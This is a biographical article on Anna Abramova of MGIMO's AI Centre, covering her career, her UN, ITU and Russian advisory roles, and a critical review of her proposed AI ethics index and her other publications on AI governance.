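# Anna Abramova, director of the MGIMO University AI Centre: career, appointments and publications

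## Education, early work and posts at MGIMO

Anna Vladimirovna Abramova is a Russian economist who directs the Artificial Intelligence Centre at MGIMO, the Moscow State Institute of International Relations. She works on the digital economy, trade policy and the international regulation of AI. In 2023 she joined the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence.

MGIMO is a university under Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that trains many of the country's diplomats. Its formal name includes the ministry, as shown on the title page of *AI Ethics Assessment at National and International Levels* (2022), a paper by Abramova and two colleagues. Ministry staff also take part in her work. Sergei Leonidchenko, a first secretary at the ministry, is on the faculty of the master's programme she directs, according to the programme's web page, *Artificial Intelligence*. G. O.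 Myasoedov, a second secretary in the ministry's department of international information security, joined a round table she moderated at a MGIMO conference, according to the MGIMO AI Centre's *The AI Agenda in the Global Regulation of the Digital Economy*.

Most available accounts of her career come from MGIMO, many of them from the centre she runs. Outside records confirm only a few points.

### Degree and consulting work

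Abramova is a candidate of economic sciences, a Russian research degree that universities usually translate as a PhD in economics. MGIMO's master's page uses the English form and describes her as an associate professor. Neither that page nor her longer profile on the MGIMO AI Centre's site gives her first degree, the title and year of her dissertation, or where she defended it. Both also omit the date of her first post at MGIMO, so it is unclear whether she rose through the university or came from elsewhere.

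According to the centre's undated profile, Abramova has spent over 15 years researching and teaching digital trade, AI and official development assistance for information and communication technology. Such assistance is government aid for things like networks and digital skills in poorer countries. The UN Industrial Development Organization's speaker page for a December 2024 forum, *Anna Abramova* (2024), uses the same wording, so she was working in at least some of these fields by 2009.

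An early record of that work appears in the *Information Economy Report 2012*, published by the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which studies how trade and technology affect poorer economies. The report covered the software industry in developing countries and argued that governments should help build software skills at home, for domestic needs as well as for export. UNCTAD ranked contributors in the acknowledgements by the size of their role. Seven people prepared the report, five supplied "major substantive inputs", and Abramova is among eleven others thanked for "additional inputs".

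So her part was modest. UNCTAD did not record which passages she helped with, and it listed her name without an affiliation or country. The identification rests on the centre's profile, which lists the same report among her work.

According to the centre's profile, she also contributed to UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report* in 2019 and 2021 and worked as a consultant for both UNCTAD and the World Bank. The centre is the only source for these claims, and the profile does not specify what she wrote for either report, which World Bank project employed her, or when. The dated parts of her record suggest that she came to AI from the economics of development and digital trade, since the 2012 report was about software and her documented AI work starts several years later.

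### The master's programme and the ADV department

In 2017, before the AI Centre opened, MGIMO created a master's programme in artificial intelligence with Microsoft, the chipmaker NVIDIA and ADV, a Russian communications group. The programme trains people to apply AI in business. It covers machine learning theory, information security, software design and digital marketing, and offers neuromarketing as an elective. The courses on the global digital economy and the regulation of AI come closest to Abramova's field. The degree takes two years and costs 450,000 roubles a year. Classes are in Russian and take place at weekends and online on Fridays. Lecturers come from MGIMO, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), Moscow State University and companies such as Yandex Cloud.

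The MGIMO AI Centre's *Open Day for the "Artificial Intelligence" Master's program* reports that Abramova described the program's graduates to applicants as digital consultants who can build technological processes in a business, devise marketing strategies and speak the same language as IT specialists. This describes an intermediary between engineers and managers, a role that fits a university whose strength is in economics and diplomacy.

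Abramova is the programme's academic director. The programme director is Elina Thorne, an investment adviser at ADV, so the company helps run the course that bears its name. MGIMO's page does not say when Abramova took the role, and it is unclear whether she helped found the programme in 2017 or took it over later.

The first class graduated on 30 June 2020, so the two-year degree probably took its first students in 2018. The graduation date comes from MGIMO University's *Digital economy* (2020), the first issue of a bilingual bulletin. According to its English text, "the majority" of these graduates had been working in the digital sector, while the Russian text puts it at only a considerable part. Neither version gives figures. The bulletin also reports that students from the master's programme took third place in a student hackathon that Microsoft ran online that summer, with a digital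 guide to Russian heritage sites for independent travellers. Their team leader, Iulia Tserekh, was later a junior researcher at the AI Centre and one of Abramova's co-authors on the 2022 paper.

The bulletin was produced by MGIMO's Department of Digital Economy and Artificial Intelligence, which shared the university's Odintsovo campus, west of Moscow, with the master's programme. The department's title included ADV's name. The first issue had a news section for the partners, in which ADV promoted a product that links television advertising to sales in shops and Microsoft presented a survey on the digital transformation of Russian companies. But the opening pages covered the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency), the Council of Europe and UNESCO. By then, Abramova and her colleague Andrey Ignatyev were helping to prepare Russian positions for the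 Council of Europe and UNESCO.

Abramova and Ignatyev produced the issue with M. S. Panova and E. E. Davydova. In the same month, the department launched a website and a discussion club. At the club's first session, on 30 October 2020, Abramova was to moderate a discussion of AI ethics between Ignatyev and Vladislav Shershulsky of Microsoft. An English-language online conference on AI governance was planned for 8 December.

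On 22 April 2021 the club moved to a larger format, with a round table in Moscow hosted by Abramova, Ignatyev and Panova. It was again in English and was streamed on YouTube. The hosts kept the theme deliberately loose and gave each speaker up to seven minutes. The programme, MGIMO University's *AI 2021* (2021), lists 15 speakers, one still to be confirmed. Anna Andreychenko, of a Moscow diagnostics centre, was to talk about computer vision in the city's radiology departments, Elza Ganeeva of Microsoft's Russian arm about responsible governance of AI, and Marko Grobelnik, co-founder of a UNESCO research centre on AI in Slovenia, about the OECD's AI observatory. The mix of state institutes, companies and foreign academics suggests that Abramova already had a fairly wide network before MGIMO had an AI centre.

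The programme also lists her in a single entry as both head of the department and associate professor in the School of International Economic Relations. She held the two posts at the same time, so a later notice that mentions only the associate professorship does not by itself mean that she had stopped heading the department.

### The AI Centre

Neither the October 2020 bulletin nor the April 2021 programme mentions an AI centre; both events and publications carried the department's name. The centre was issuing research papers by 2022. A note at the back of *AI Ethics Assessment* dates the centre's founding to October and the paper to February.

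The centre was therefore probably founded in October 2021. This is an inference, because the April programme could have left out a centre that already existed. But the department announced a website, a club and a conference in its October 2020 bulletin, and would hardly have left out a new research centre founded that month.

Abramova has led the centre since MGIMO set it up, according to a notice by the MGIMO AI Centre (2025). Neither the notice nor her profile has information on who appointed her or whether there were other candidates. The simplest explanation for her appointment is that the centre took over work she was already leading. The department's December 2020 conference was titled "AI: Global dimension", and the centre now holds a yearly conference under almost the same name. The centre also publishes a monthly digest, similar to the department's monthly bulletin.

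The centre wrote in a note to the 2022 paper that its purpose was to strengthen international cooperation and to work with everyone active in the digital economy, in Russia and abroad. It researches national AI policies, trade (especially digital trade), sustainable development and AI ethics. It also offers consulting and policy advice to companies and government agencies, so it is not a detached observer of either, which matters when reading its publications. On the UNIDO forum page, Abramova describes the centre as specialising in international questions of AI development, "including regulation and development aid".

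The MGIMO AI Centre chose entrepreneurship as the theme of its conference on 14 November 2025, according to its *Annual Conference "AI Global Dimension 2025"* (2025). Abramova was to moderate a session on state support for AI projects and on ways for Russian IT companies to export more. Nikolay Trzhaskal of FabricaONE.AI, who also teaches on the master's programme, was to moderate a second session, on what support businesses need.

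Part of the money comes from Priority-2030, a Russian state programme that funds university development. Abramova and colleagues thanked its leaders and coordinators for making their 2022 research possible. The programme also funded the centre's participation in the ITU's AI for Good Summit in Geneva in July 2026, according to the MGIMO AI Centre (2026). Neither source gives the amount or shows whether the programme covers salaries or only particular projects.

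Several of the centre's staff hold other jobs. Alexey Sazhinov also works at a federal state institution, where he heads the project office of "Digital Attaché", a service that promotes Russian IT companies abroad. The MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Addresses the Federation Council on Global AI Governance* describes him appearing in both roles beside Abramova at a meeting in the Federation Council, the upper house of Russia's parliament. Oleg Gurov, a research fellow with a PhD in philosophy, is also an associate professor of economics at Moscow State University and teaches on the MGIMO master's programme. In September 2025 he represented the centre at a conference of the Russian Academy of Sciences, where he spoke about generative AI and the quality of students' research, according to the MGIMO AI Centre (2025). In 2022 the staff also included Tserekh and Anastasia Ryzhkova, a researcher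 with a PhD. The centre's staff overlaps considerably with that of the master's programme, and the outside posts link the centre directly to the state's export promotion and to other universities.

### The course for diplomats

Abramova is the academic supervisor of a course for foreign-service staff, which the MGIMO AI Centre describes in *AI for Diplomats of Central Eurasia*. Of the centre's training work, this course is the closest to MGIMO's traditional business. The centre created it with the ITU and the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), an intergovernmental body that links the communications authorities of post-Soviet states.

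The course is meant for diplomats who now negotiate international rules for AI and also use it in their own work. It starts with how AI works and moves on to regulation, technical standards and the world market, including Central Eurasia. Another block covers big data, personal data protection, testing and information security. The course then turns to the uses of AI in diplomatic practice, with exercises in analysing and grouping information, preparing documents, working in several languages and checking what an AI system has produced. It also covers confidentiality, algorithmic bias and the need to keep a human in charge of decisions.

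Lecturers come from MGIMO, MIPT, a telecommunications university in St Petersburg, the ITU and the RCC. The centre presents the course as a model that other regions could adopt with small adjustments, but offers thin evidence for this. It gives no enrolment figures and no measure of what participants learned, only three warm testimonials. These come from the head of the department of international relations and diplomacy at Yerevan State University, the president of an AI foundation and an official of Russia's science ministry, none of whom the centre identifies as a serving diplomat.

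### Presidential certificate and present post

On 23 June 2025 President Vladimir Putin awarded Abramova a Presidential Certificate of Honour "for her significant contribution to the implementation of socially important projects", which the citation does not name. The MGIMO AI Centre linked the award to her scientific, expert and teaching work on digital technology and AI, her part in international cooperation, and her support for education, culture and sustainable development. In the same notice, the centre described the master's programme as a joint product of MGIMO and MIPT with ADV's support, and did not mention Microsoft and NVIDIA, two of the three founding partners.

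She was still director of the centre in the summer of 2026. On 8 July, at the Geneva summit, she moderated a panel on how to measure the readiness of countries and organisations to adopt AI, with representatives of the ITU, UNESCO, the OECD and the UN Development Programme. It was announced the same day that the centre would join a regional "sandbox" for AI pilot projects under the RCC. The AI Ethics Advisory Council, a Russian body, also lists her as the centre's director.

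It is less clear whether she still heads the department. She was its head in April 2021 and in 2022, and the master's page, which MGIMO must have updated after she joined the UN body in 2023, still lists her in the post. So does the UNIDO page of December 2024, but it repeats the centre's standing profile almost word for word and may already have been out of date. The centre called her its head and an associate professor in June 2025, its director and the academic supervisor of the master's programme that November, and simply its director in July 2026. Short notices often leave out titles, but the one about the presidential certificate was a formal tribute that listed her roles in some detail, and it would be strange to omit that she headed a department. She may have given up the post in early 2025, or the centre may just have stopped mentioning it. The undated profile on the centre's site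 still lists her as head of the department.

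## Appointments to United Nations, regional and Russian bodies

### The UN advisory body

At a press conference in New York on 26 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a new advisory body on artificial intelligence. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people, starting with Abramova, and identifies her as director of the MGIMO AI Centre. She is the only person listed under the Russian Federation, while three are listed under the United States and two under China. The members include Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill; Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; and Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI.

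According to a UN statement carried by The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, the body's members were to build a scientific consensus on the risks of AI, help use the technology for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and strengthen international cooperation on governing it. The *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* describes their job as analysing and advancing recommendations for the international governance of AI. They could advise Guterres but had no power to make rules.

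MGIMO held a seminar on the interim report on 28 February 2024 for federal officials, companies, research institutes and universities. The MGIMO AI Centre's background note for the event, *Discussion on the Interim report "Governing AI for Humanity"* (2024), called Abramova a Russian representative on the advisory body. The UN's *FAQ* on its later scientific panel instead calls the body a temporary expert group, and the 2023 list gives each member's country without stating that any government sent them. It is unclear who nominated Abramova.

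The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024, the month of the UN's Summit of the Future. It does not bind member states. The MGIMO AI Centre's *Final Report of the UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* names Abramova among the UN report's expert authors, which is reasonable because she belonged to the group that wrote it collectively. The centre did not link her to any particular chapter or recommendation, so no specific passage can be credited to her.

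The body finished its work with that report, so Abramova is now a former member, although the centre's profile still describes her as a member "since 2023". She continued to present the report's recommendations afterwards. On 19 December 2024 she did so in Vienna, at an event on digital trade law run by the secretariat of UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, according to the MGIMO AI Centre's *Ms Abramova presented the recommendations of the report* (2024). The centre does not mention her holding any post with UNCITRAL.

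### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The proposals in the final report included a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue open to every country. Member states took up both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field. It must produce a report every year and may also write shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. Unlike the advisory body, it is permanent, and it does not prescribe policy. It presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum without regulatory powers where governments, companies, researchers and civil society compare their approaches.

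Abramova is not a member of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and Guterres announced his 40 candidates on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The only Russian listed in the UN's *Panel Members* is Andrei Neznamov, who works on AI governance at the state-owned bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's AI ethics commission, on which Abramova sits. It is unclear whether she applied to the panel.

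The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States objected to the panel itself as an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained, and its delegate voiced "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, Neznamov, citing close links with Russian institutions and a possible conflict of interest.

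Her only documented contact with the panel that spring was as a participant in an open question-and-answer meeting on 6 March 2026 (MGIMO AI Centre, *Anna Abramova Took Part in a UN Open Meeting*, 2026). Organisations and outside experts could share their views there, so she did not need to hold any office to take part. The centre also gave 6 March as the date of the panel's first meeting, but the UN dates that meeting to 3 March, when the members elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

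### AI in public-private partnerships

Abramova joined a UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) group as an expert, according to an undated notice from the MGIMO AI Centre, *Anna Abramova joined the new working group*. The group works on using AI in public-private partnerships, in which companies finance, build or run public infrastructure under contract with a government. Member states approved this new work at the eighth session of UNECE's working party on public-private partnerships. That session was probably in late 2024, since the ninth was in November 2025.

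The group's main product is a series of policy briefs on how infrastructure projects already use AI and whether AI could predict what infrastructure a country will need. UNECE's description of the series, reproduced in The Living Library's *Policy Briefs series on AI & PPPs*, covers both the benefits of using AI in these projects (lower transaction costs and quicker procedures) and the risks. It attributes the drafting to unnamed "leading experts" working under the UNECE secretariat.

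UNECE published the first brief, an introduction to the series, on 11 November 2025. Later briefs are to cover planning, financial modelling, public consultation and procurement. Abramova contributed to the first brief, according to the MGIMO AI Centre (2025), which called her co-chair of the group. On 24 November she was a panellist at the working party's ninth session in Geneva, where the MGIMO AI Centre (2025) described her only as a member.

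The two notices are less than two weeks apart. They are compatible, since a co-chair is also a member, but it is odd that the centre dropped the more senior title for a UNECE event. The MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Speaks at the 10th UNECE International PPP Forum* (2026), about her talk at UNECE's partnership forum in Barcelona on 28 April 2026, uses neither title. A UNECE committee document confirms that the series exists, but the only evidence for her place in the group, and especially for the co-chair title, comes from the centre itself.

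### The ITU's AI readiness group

Her work for the ITU is better documented. On 12 March 2025 the ITU invited people to join an expert group on its AI Readiness Framework (ITU, 2025). The MGIMO AI Centre's undated *Anna Abramova joined the ITU international expert group on AI readiness assessment* reports that she joined, presumably after that invitation.

The ITU uses "AI readiness" to mean a country's or organisation's ability to benefit from adopting AI. In September 2024 the agency named six factors behind it: open data, research, infrastructure for deployment, technical standards, open-source software, and "sandboxes" where developers can test systems. The experts' job was to refine the measures and comment on pilot projects where participants applied AI to practical problems.

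The results appeared in January 2026 in the ITU's interim report *AI Ready*, which extends the framework to 13 dimensions and describes a self-assessment toolkit. Users can give more weight to their region's priorities. One finding is that poor data quality, weak data governance and limited internet access hold countries back. The report also treats participation in international standard-setting as part of readiness, because countries that don't take part have little influence over the technical rules they later depend on.

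The report lists Abramova among its 32 contributors, with MGIMO as her affiliation. The better-known figure of 88 specialists from 38 countries covers all the ITU's expert groups. About a third of those specialists came from universities and nearly a third from ministries and regulators, and 62.5% were from developing countries.

The MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Contributed to the Preparation of an International Telecommunication Union (ITU)* (2026) calls her a co-author and credits her with work on digital skills, innovation, regulation, standards and international coordination. The ITU does not divide the text by contributor, so this breakdown has no outside confirmation. RCC's *ITU Publications on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the post-Soviet communications body that helped create her course for diplomats, also calls her a co-author and lists her as associate professor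 and director of the AI Centre. It too omits the department headship, which slightly strengthens the case that she had given it up.

### The OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe

Before her UN appointment, Abramova belonged to an OECD working group on classifying AI systems. Governments wanted a common way to describe systems as different as a credit-scoring program and a self-driving car before deciding how to regulate them. The group met 13 times between February 2020 and March 2021, and the OECD released a draft for public comment (OECD, 2021). The draft classified AI systems by context, data, model and task. The final version (OECD, 2022) split context into two categories, one for effects on people and the planet and one for the economic setting.

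Both versions list her as a member, which is good outside confirmation of the appointment, but they do not show when she joined or which meetings she attended. They place her under Russia, alongside her MGIMO colleague Andrey Ignatyev, whose listed affiliation was the Ministry of Economic Development. Many of the other academics are under a separate heading for civil society and academia, so her placement suggests that she took part as one of Russia's experts. Russia was not the only country with academics listed under it, as Ireland's two entries were also university researchers. Marko Grobelnik, one of the co-chairs, was also on the programme of her April 2021 round table.

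The MGIMO AI Centre states in its profile that Abramova has been a member of Russia's delegations to UNESCO and the Council of Europe, but gives no dates. She worked on Russian positions for the two organisations in 2020, so she was involved by then.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, worked on a possible legal framework for AI. According to its minutes from 2021, a Russian delegation took part and refused to support a chapter on the use of AI in the public sector. The minutes refer to the Russian representative as "his", so someone other than Abramova delivered that objection. Any role she had there must have ended by March 2022, when the Council expelled Russia shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine (The Moscow Times, 2026). The expulsion did not affect her work at UNESCO, which is a separate organisation.

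### Model laws for the post-Soviet states

Abramova joined an expert council that serves the RCC and the Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a grouping of post-Soviet countries. The MGIMO AI Centre (2025) announced her membership in a notice that also covered the council's meeting of 20 March. The council tries to align the member countries' digital and telecommunications laws and drafts recommendations for their parliaments.

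At the March meeting the council approved several additions to the CIS plan for model laws in 2026–2028 and discussed a draft model law on AI technologies. The experts wanted clear definitions as a basis for any later rules. It is unclear from the notice whether Abramova attended or worked on the draft. The centre is also the only source for her membership of the council. The RCC's January 2026 notice lists her in its "academic community" but does not mention the council.

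### Commissions and briefings in Russia

Her best-documented Russian appointment is to the commission for the AI Ethics Code, a voluntary set of principles for companies and institutions. Leading Russian technology companies adopted the code at a forum on AI ethics, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*. Representatives of the signatories elect the commission, which coordinates their work and oversees groups that publish advice on ethical problems in developing and using AI. Abramova was among the members elected in July 2024, according to the AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024). The vote also returned Neznamov as chairman. The other members came mostly from universities and from companies such as Yandex.

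It is unclear whether she also sat on the previous commission. By the time of the vote, more than 380 participants from 21 jurisdictions had joined the code, and the Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* puts the number at over 900 organisations by 2025. The code has spread, but these figures do not measure how closely signatories follow it. Speakers at the July meeting praised self-regulation for letting the industry grow quickly.

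Within the commission, Abramova leads the working group on methods for assessing the risks and humanitarian impact of AI systems. The job is to develop and monitor these methods, which is close to the subject of her 2022 paper on AI ethics assessment. The AI Ethics Advisory Council confirms the post but gives no date.

She is also one of the 30 members of the council, which is separate from the commission, although many people sit on both. The council brings together AI specialists and clergy, including several Orthodox priests, a rabbi and a mufti, and takes questions from the public about the ethics of technology. Its stated aim is to keep technological progress in harmony with "the spiritual foundations of society". Abramova's entry lists no special office on the council.

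The centre's profile lists two more Russian posts, on the national commission for UNESCO and on a "National Committee for AI". It gives no dates for either and does not explain what the committee is or who set it up. No outside source confirms either post.

On 1 July 2025 Abramova briefed the AI section of a council on the digital economy that advises the Federation Council. According to the MGIMO AI Centre, she presented the main points of *Governing AI for Humanity* and the work of the UN advisory body, which had finished months earlier. The audience included members of the Federation Council, federal officials and large IT companies, and the discussion also covered citizens' digital rights and the adoption of international technical standards. She spoke by invitation, and the talk did not give her a seat on the digital economy council.

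### New Delhi and Geneva, 2026

Abramova went to New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026. On the last day Guterres spoke at a discussion on the role of science in governing AI. He also met members of the old advisory body and the new scientific panel in person, according to the MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Takes Part in the International India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The centre did not say whether Abramova was at that meeting, though as a former member of the advisory body she may well have been.

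Abramova was in Geneva in July for the AI for Good summit and the first full session of the Global Dialogue. On 5 July she joined a discussion at World Trade Organization headquarters about making different countries' AI rules work together. A unit of the UN's office for digital technologies organised the discussion, and she spoke on trade and competition policy, according to the MGIMO AI Centre (2026).

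The Global Dialogue opened the next day, nearly two years after the advisory body had proposed it. According to the MGIMO AI Centre, Abramova took part in the session and, on 6 July, attended a meeting that Guterres held with members of the advisory body and the scientific panel. She was connected to that meeting through her past membership of the advisory body. The centre did not describe her as a delegate of the Russian government or as holding any office in the Dialogue.

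## Publications and stated positions on AI governance

Abramova's most detailed work on AI is a proposal for an index that would score countries on AI ethics. She wrote it in 2022 with her colleagues Anastasia Ryzhkova and Iulia Tserekh. The three also wrote a study of inequality that year, and Abramova has since published on diplomacy and the creative industries. Her views on how the world should govern AI appear mostly in short conference remarks, which her centre reported and often paraphrased.

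### The AI ethics index

Several international AI indexes existed by 2022, including Stanford University's AI Index and the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. Abramova and colleagues argued that these covered technology and economics but left out ethics. They proposed to fill this gap with an index based on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, the OECD's AI principles and the OECD classification of AI systems that Abramova had worked on. To design it, they read reports by international organisations, studied cases from leading companies and consulted unnamed experts.

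The index covers four stakeholders: government, business, civil society and research centres. Each has its own groups of indicators, and four more indicator groups apply to all of them.

| Stakeholder | Groups of indicators |
|---|---|
| Government | Ethical use cases; AI ethics employers; state funding for AI ethics; state policy |
| Business | Ethical use cases; AI ethics employers; private investment in AI ethics; cooperation with start-ups; transparency; ethics codes |
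| Civil society | NGOs working on AI ethics; events on AI ethics |
| Research centres and think tanks | AI ethics research centres; registered intellectual property; ethical issues in research and development; publications; events on AI ethics; researchers |
| Common to all | Digital infrastructure; research investment; AI literacy; use of AI in education |

This makes 22 entries, but the paper counts 19 groups and does not explain how. Counting the three groups that appear under two stakeholders (ethical use cases, employers and events) only once gives 19. So does leaving out AI literacy, research investment and digital infrastructure, which the paper introduces separately as "three subindexes".

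Many of the groups measure activity, such as publications, meetings and spending on AI ethics. The groups on transparency and ethical use cases come closer to measuring conduct, but none counts people harmed by AI systems. A country with many conferences on AI ethics could score points even if its companies used AI badly.

The authors call the national score the index of ethical development, or InED. With their notation slightly simplified, the formula for country i is:

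InEDᵢ = Σⱼ γⱼ × (Sᵢⱼ + Lᵢⱼ + Rᵢⱼ + Dᵢⱼ + Eᵢⱼ)

The country's score is the sum of its stakeholders' scores. The score for each stakeholder j is the sum of the five terms in brackets, multiplied by the stakeholder's weight, γ. S is "significance", meaning how much the stakeholder contributes to AI ethics. L is AI literacy, R research investment, D digital infrastructure and E the use of AI in education. Significance is calculated by multiplying a sub-indicator by another weight, α. The paper contains no rule for combining several sub-indicators, though presumably one adds them.

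Suppose a country has only two stakeholders, with these invented values:

| | Significance | AI literacy | Research investment | Digital infrastructure | AI in education | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Business | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

With a weight of 0.6 for government and 0.4 for business, the country scores 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.4 × 2.6 = 2.96. Swapping the weights lowers the score to 2.84, although nothing in the country has changed.

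This matters because γ was meant to reflect the "national highlights" of AI ethics strategies. A second country with sums of 2.8 for government and 3.0 for business would score 2.88, behind the first, if government had the larger weight, and 2.92, ahead of it, if business did. If each country used its own weights, the ranking would partly compare their strategies, and a government could raise its country's score by giving more weight to whatever it already did well.

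The notation leaves some doubt about whether the weights are meant to vary by country. In the formula, γ has no country label, which suggests one set of weights for everyone, but α has one, and the paper also ties α to national strategy. Scores would be comparable between countries only if all of them used the same values for both. National weights would make more sense for following a single country over time. The inputs, which range from venture capital to numbers of conferences, also need a common scale, and the paper does not provide one.

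A more basic problem is that only significance is directly about ethics. The other four terms mostly measure how well equipped a country is for AI. In the example, significance accounts for 0.52 of the 2.96 points. A rich country with fast networks and good AI courses could get a high ethics score while doing little about ethics. The index is therefore closer to a measure of AI readiness, the subject of Abramova's later work for the ITU. The authors partly acknowledged this when they wrote that the index would show countries' average "readiness to face" a wide range of challenges.

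They did not score any country. They expected to take data from UNESCO, the OECD, UNCTAD, the ITU and the World Bank, but thought these databases insufficient because AI ethics requires information about particular products and parts of the industry. They thought national statistics offices would have to collect more data and surveys would have to supply the rest. They also warned that people in different cultures see AI's role in society differently, which makes consensus harder, and that national security would keep some parts of the AI sector out of the surveys. Secrecy looks the hardest of these obstacles to overcome, because better statistics would not help with it, and the gaps would probably be largest in countries with big military AI programmes.

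Abramova presented the index in September 2022 at a conference of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Central Economics and Mathematics Institute. She suggested it could serve "as a basis for assessing ethical impact" together with the OECD's principles, according to the MGIMO AI Centre's *The conference "Artificial Societies and Information Technologies"*.

The details of the calculation were left to later papers. *Global AI Ethics Assessment Key Subindexes* (Abramova, Ryzhkova and Tserekh, 2022) proposed an expert method for estimating the level of AI ethics in business. *AI Ethics Assessment at National and International Levels. Key Subindexes* (2022), by the same three authors, dealt with government and state policy. Another 2022 paper by Abramova and colleagues covered research centres and think tanks.

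The MGIMO AI Centre's *Elaboration of the methodological basis for calculation of subindex_business*, a collective study of Russian business in 2024, is the nearest thing to a computed index. The researchers wanted to find out how important ethics is to Russian organisations and businesspeople who develop or introduce AI. Even a complete result would cover only one sub-index for one country. The full index has no known country ranking, so it is still a proposal four years later.

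### Digital inequality

One purpose of the index was to show how unequally countries benefit from AI. The same three authors, Abramova, Ryzhkova and Tserekh, examined this inequality in a 2022 Russian-language study, *Развитие ИИ в условиях цифрового неравенства* ("The development of AI under digital inequality").

They began with the digital divide, a term from the 1990s for unequal access to computers and the internet. Access is only part of the problem, because people who are already online also differ. The study uses five such differences identified by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Eszter Hargittai: people's equipment, their freedom to use it, their skills, the help available to them, and their reasons for using the internet. Someone who can go online only at work, for example, may have less freedom because their employer monitors the connection or blocks sites.

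Abramova and colleagues then moved from digital inequality to "AI inequality", meaning differences in who can create and use AI systems. A country where nearly everyone is online may still lack the data, computing power and skills to build AI, so the problem is not confined to poor countries. They propose measuring it by looking at national AI strategies, infrastructure and data suited to AI, and AI literacy. The ethics index also covers infrastructure and literacy, so the same data could be used for both. But the study gives no formula for AI inequality and no figures for any country.

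The risks it covers are mostly social. One is that society could split between people with the infrastructure to process large amounts of data quickly, people who can process it more slowly, and people with no infrastructure. The authors wrote that automation first threatened middle-income jobs but was starting to affect low-paid work in shops and warehouses, and that those workers would need retraining fast. They also argued that productivity gains from new technology should go more towards reducing inequality than towards efficiency, and that internet access should count as a basic need, like water and electricity.

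The evidence for these risks is uneven. The firmest figures come from the mobile industry association GSMA, which found in 2020 that 300 million fewer women than men used mobile internet in low- and middle-income countries, and that women there were 20% less likely to own a smartphone. These figures are about phones and relate only indirectly to AI. The study's warning that humanity was going backwards in personal development is supported with a World Economic Forum forecast about inflation. The study is more useful as a guide to earlier research on the digital divide than as evidence about AI.

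### AI in diplomacy

Abramova wrote about the international politics of AI in *«Цифра» и искусственный интеллект на службе дипломатии* ("Digital technology and artificial intelligence in the service of diplomacy"), a collective report by Zinovieva, Tsvetkova and colleagues. Its editor, Elena Zinovieva, is deputy director of an MGIMO centre for international information security. Abramova shares credit for the section on AI regulation with Anna Sytnik of St Petersburg State University and Alexandra Ulanova, who teaches philosophy at MGIMO. The report does not credit parts of the section individually, so no particular view in it can be attributed to Abramova alone. They apparently wrote the section in late 2023, since they call 2023 the current year and mention a conference that November.

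The three authors were worried about unequal power over data. They explained that language models learn by predicting the next word, so developers need enormous amounts of text, and that rich countries and large companies hold most of the resources for this. A company that attracts more users also gathers more data from them, which strengthens its position. Firms in richer countries also hire cheap labour in poorer ones to label data. The authors called this pattern "digital colonialism" and "AI colonialism", and pointed out that Russia had raised the same concern in its 2023 proposal for a UN convention on information security.

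They also expected AI to divide the internet further. They thought that the ratings people give a model's answers, which developers use to adjust the model after the first stage of training, would reflect the outlook of the country where this work takes place. They thought Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, and OpenAI's ChatGPT would very likely explain the causes of the US–China trade war differently. This prediction is plausible, but they did not test it.

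On regulation, they reviewed the work of the OECD, UNESCO, the G20 and the European Union, and left open whether the world needed new UN initiatives on AI. They reported Russia's position that states should not create supranational bodies to supervise AI, and added that any new UN body would need a clear remit to avoid duplicating existing work. Abramova had just joined the UN advisory body, which later proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue, both compatible with Russia's position.

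The treatment of individual countries is less balanced. The authors wrote that the United States wanted to settle norms in closed groups such as the G7 and then spread them worldwide. They described Russia's approach without the same scepticism, using Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov's words about equality, mutual interests and shared responsibility. This is unsurprising in a report edited at a foreign ministry university, but it makes the section less useful as an independent comparison.

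### AI in the creative industries

More recently, Abramova returned to economics with an article in the journal *Artificial Societies* on demand for AI in the creative industries. *New Article by Anna Abramova on the Role of AI*, an undated notice from the MGIMO AI Centre, attributes that demand to factors ranging from digital infrastructure to regulation and ethics, but does not describe her method or findings.

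*AI in Creative Industries*, a related study by the MGIMO AI Centre, gives a better idea of the centre's thinking, although its web page does not name the authors. It covers developments up to November 2025 and may date from about then. The researchers compared ways of classifying the creative industries, including those of UNESCO, China, South Korea and Russia, and concluded that AI does not yet need a classification of its own. They also found that demand depends on infrastructure, skills, copyright rules, government policy and access to finance. On the supply side, they found that good output is no longer enough to make a system competitive, and that developers increasingly need to know where their data came from and manage the legal risks of using it.

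### Ethics and human-centred design

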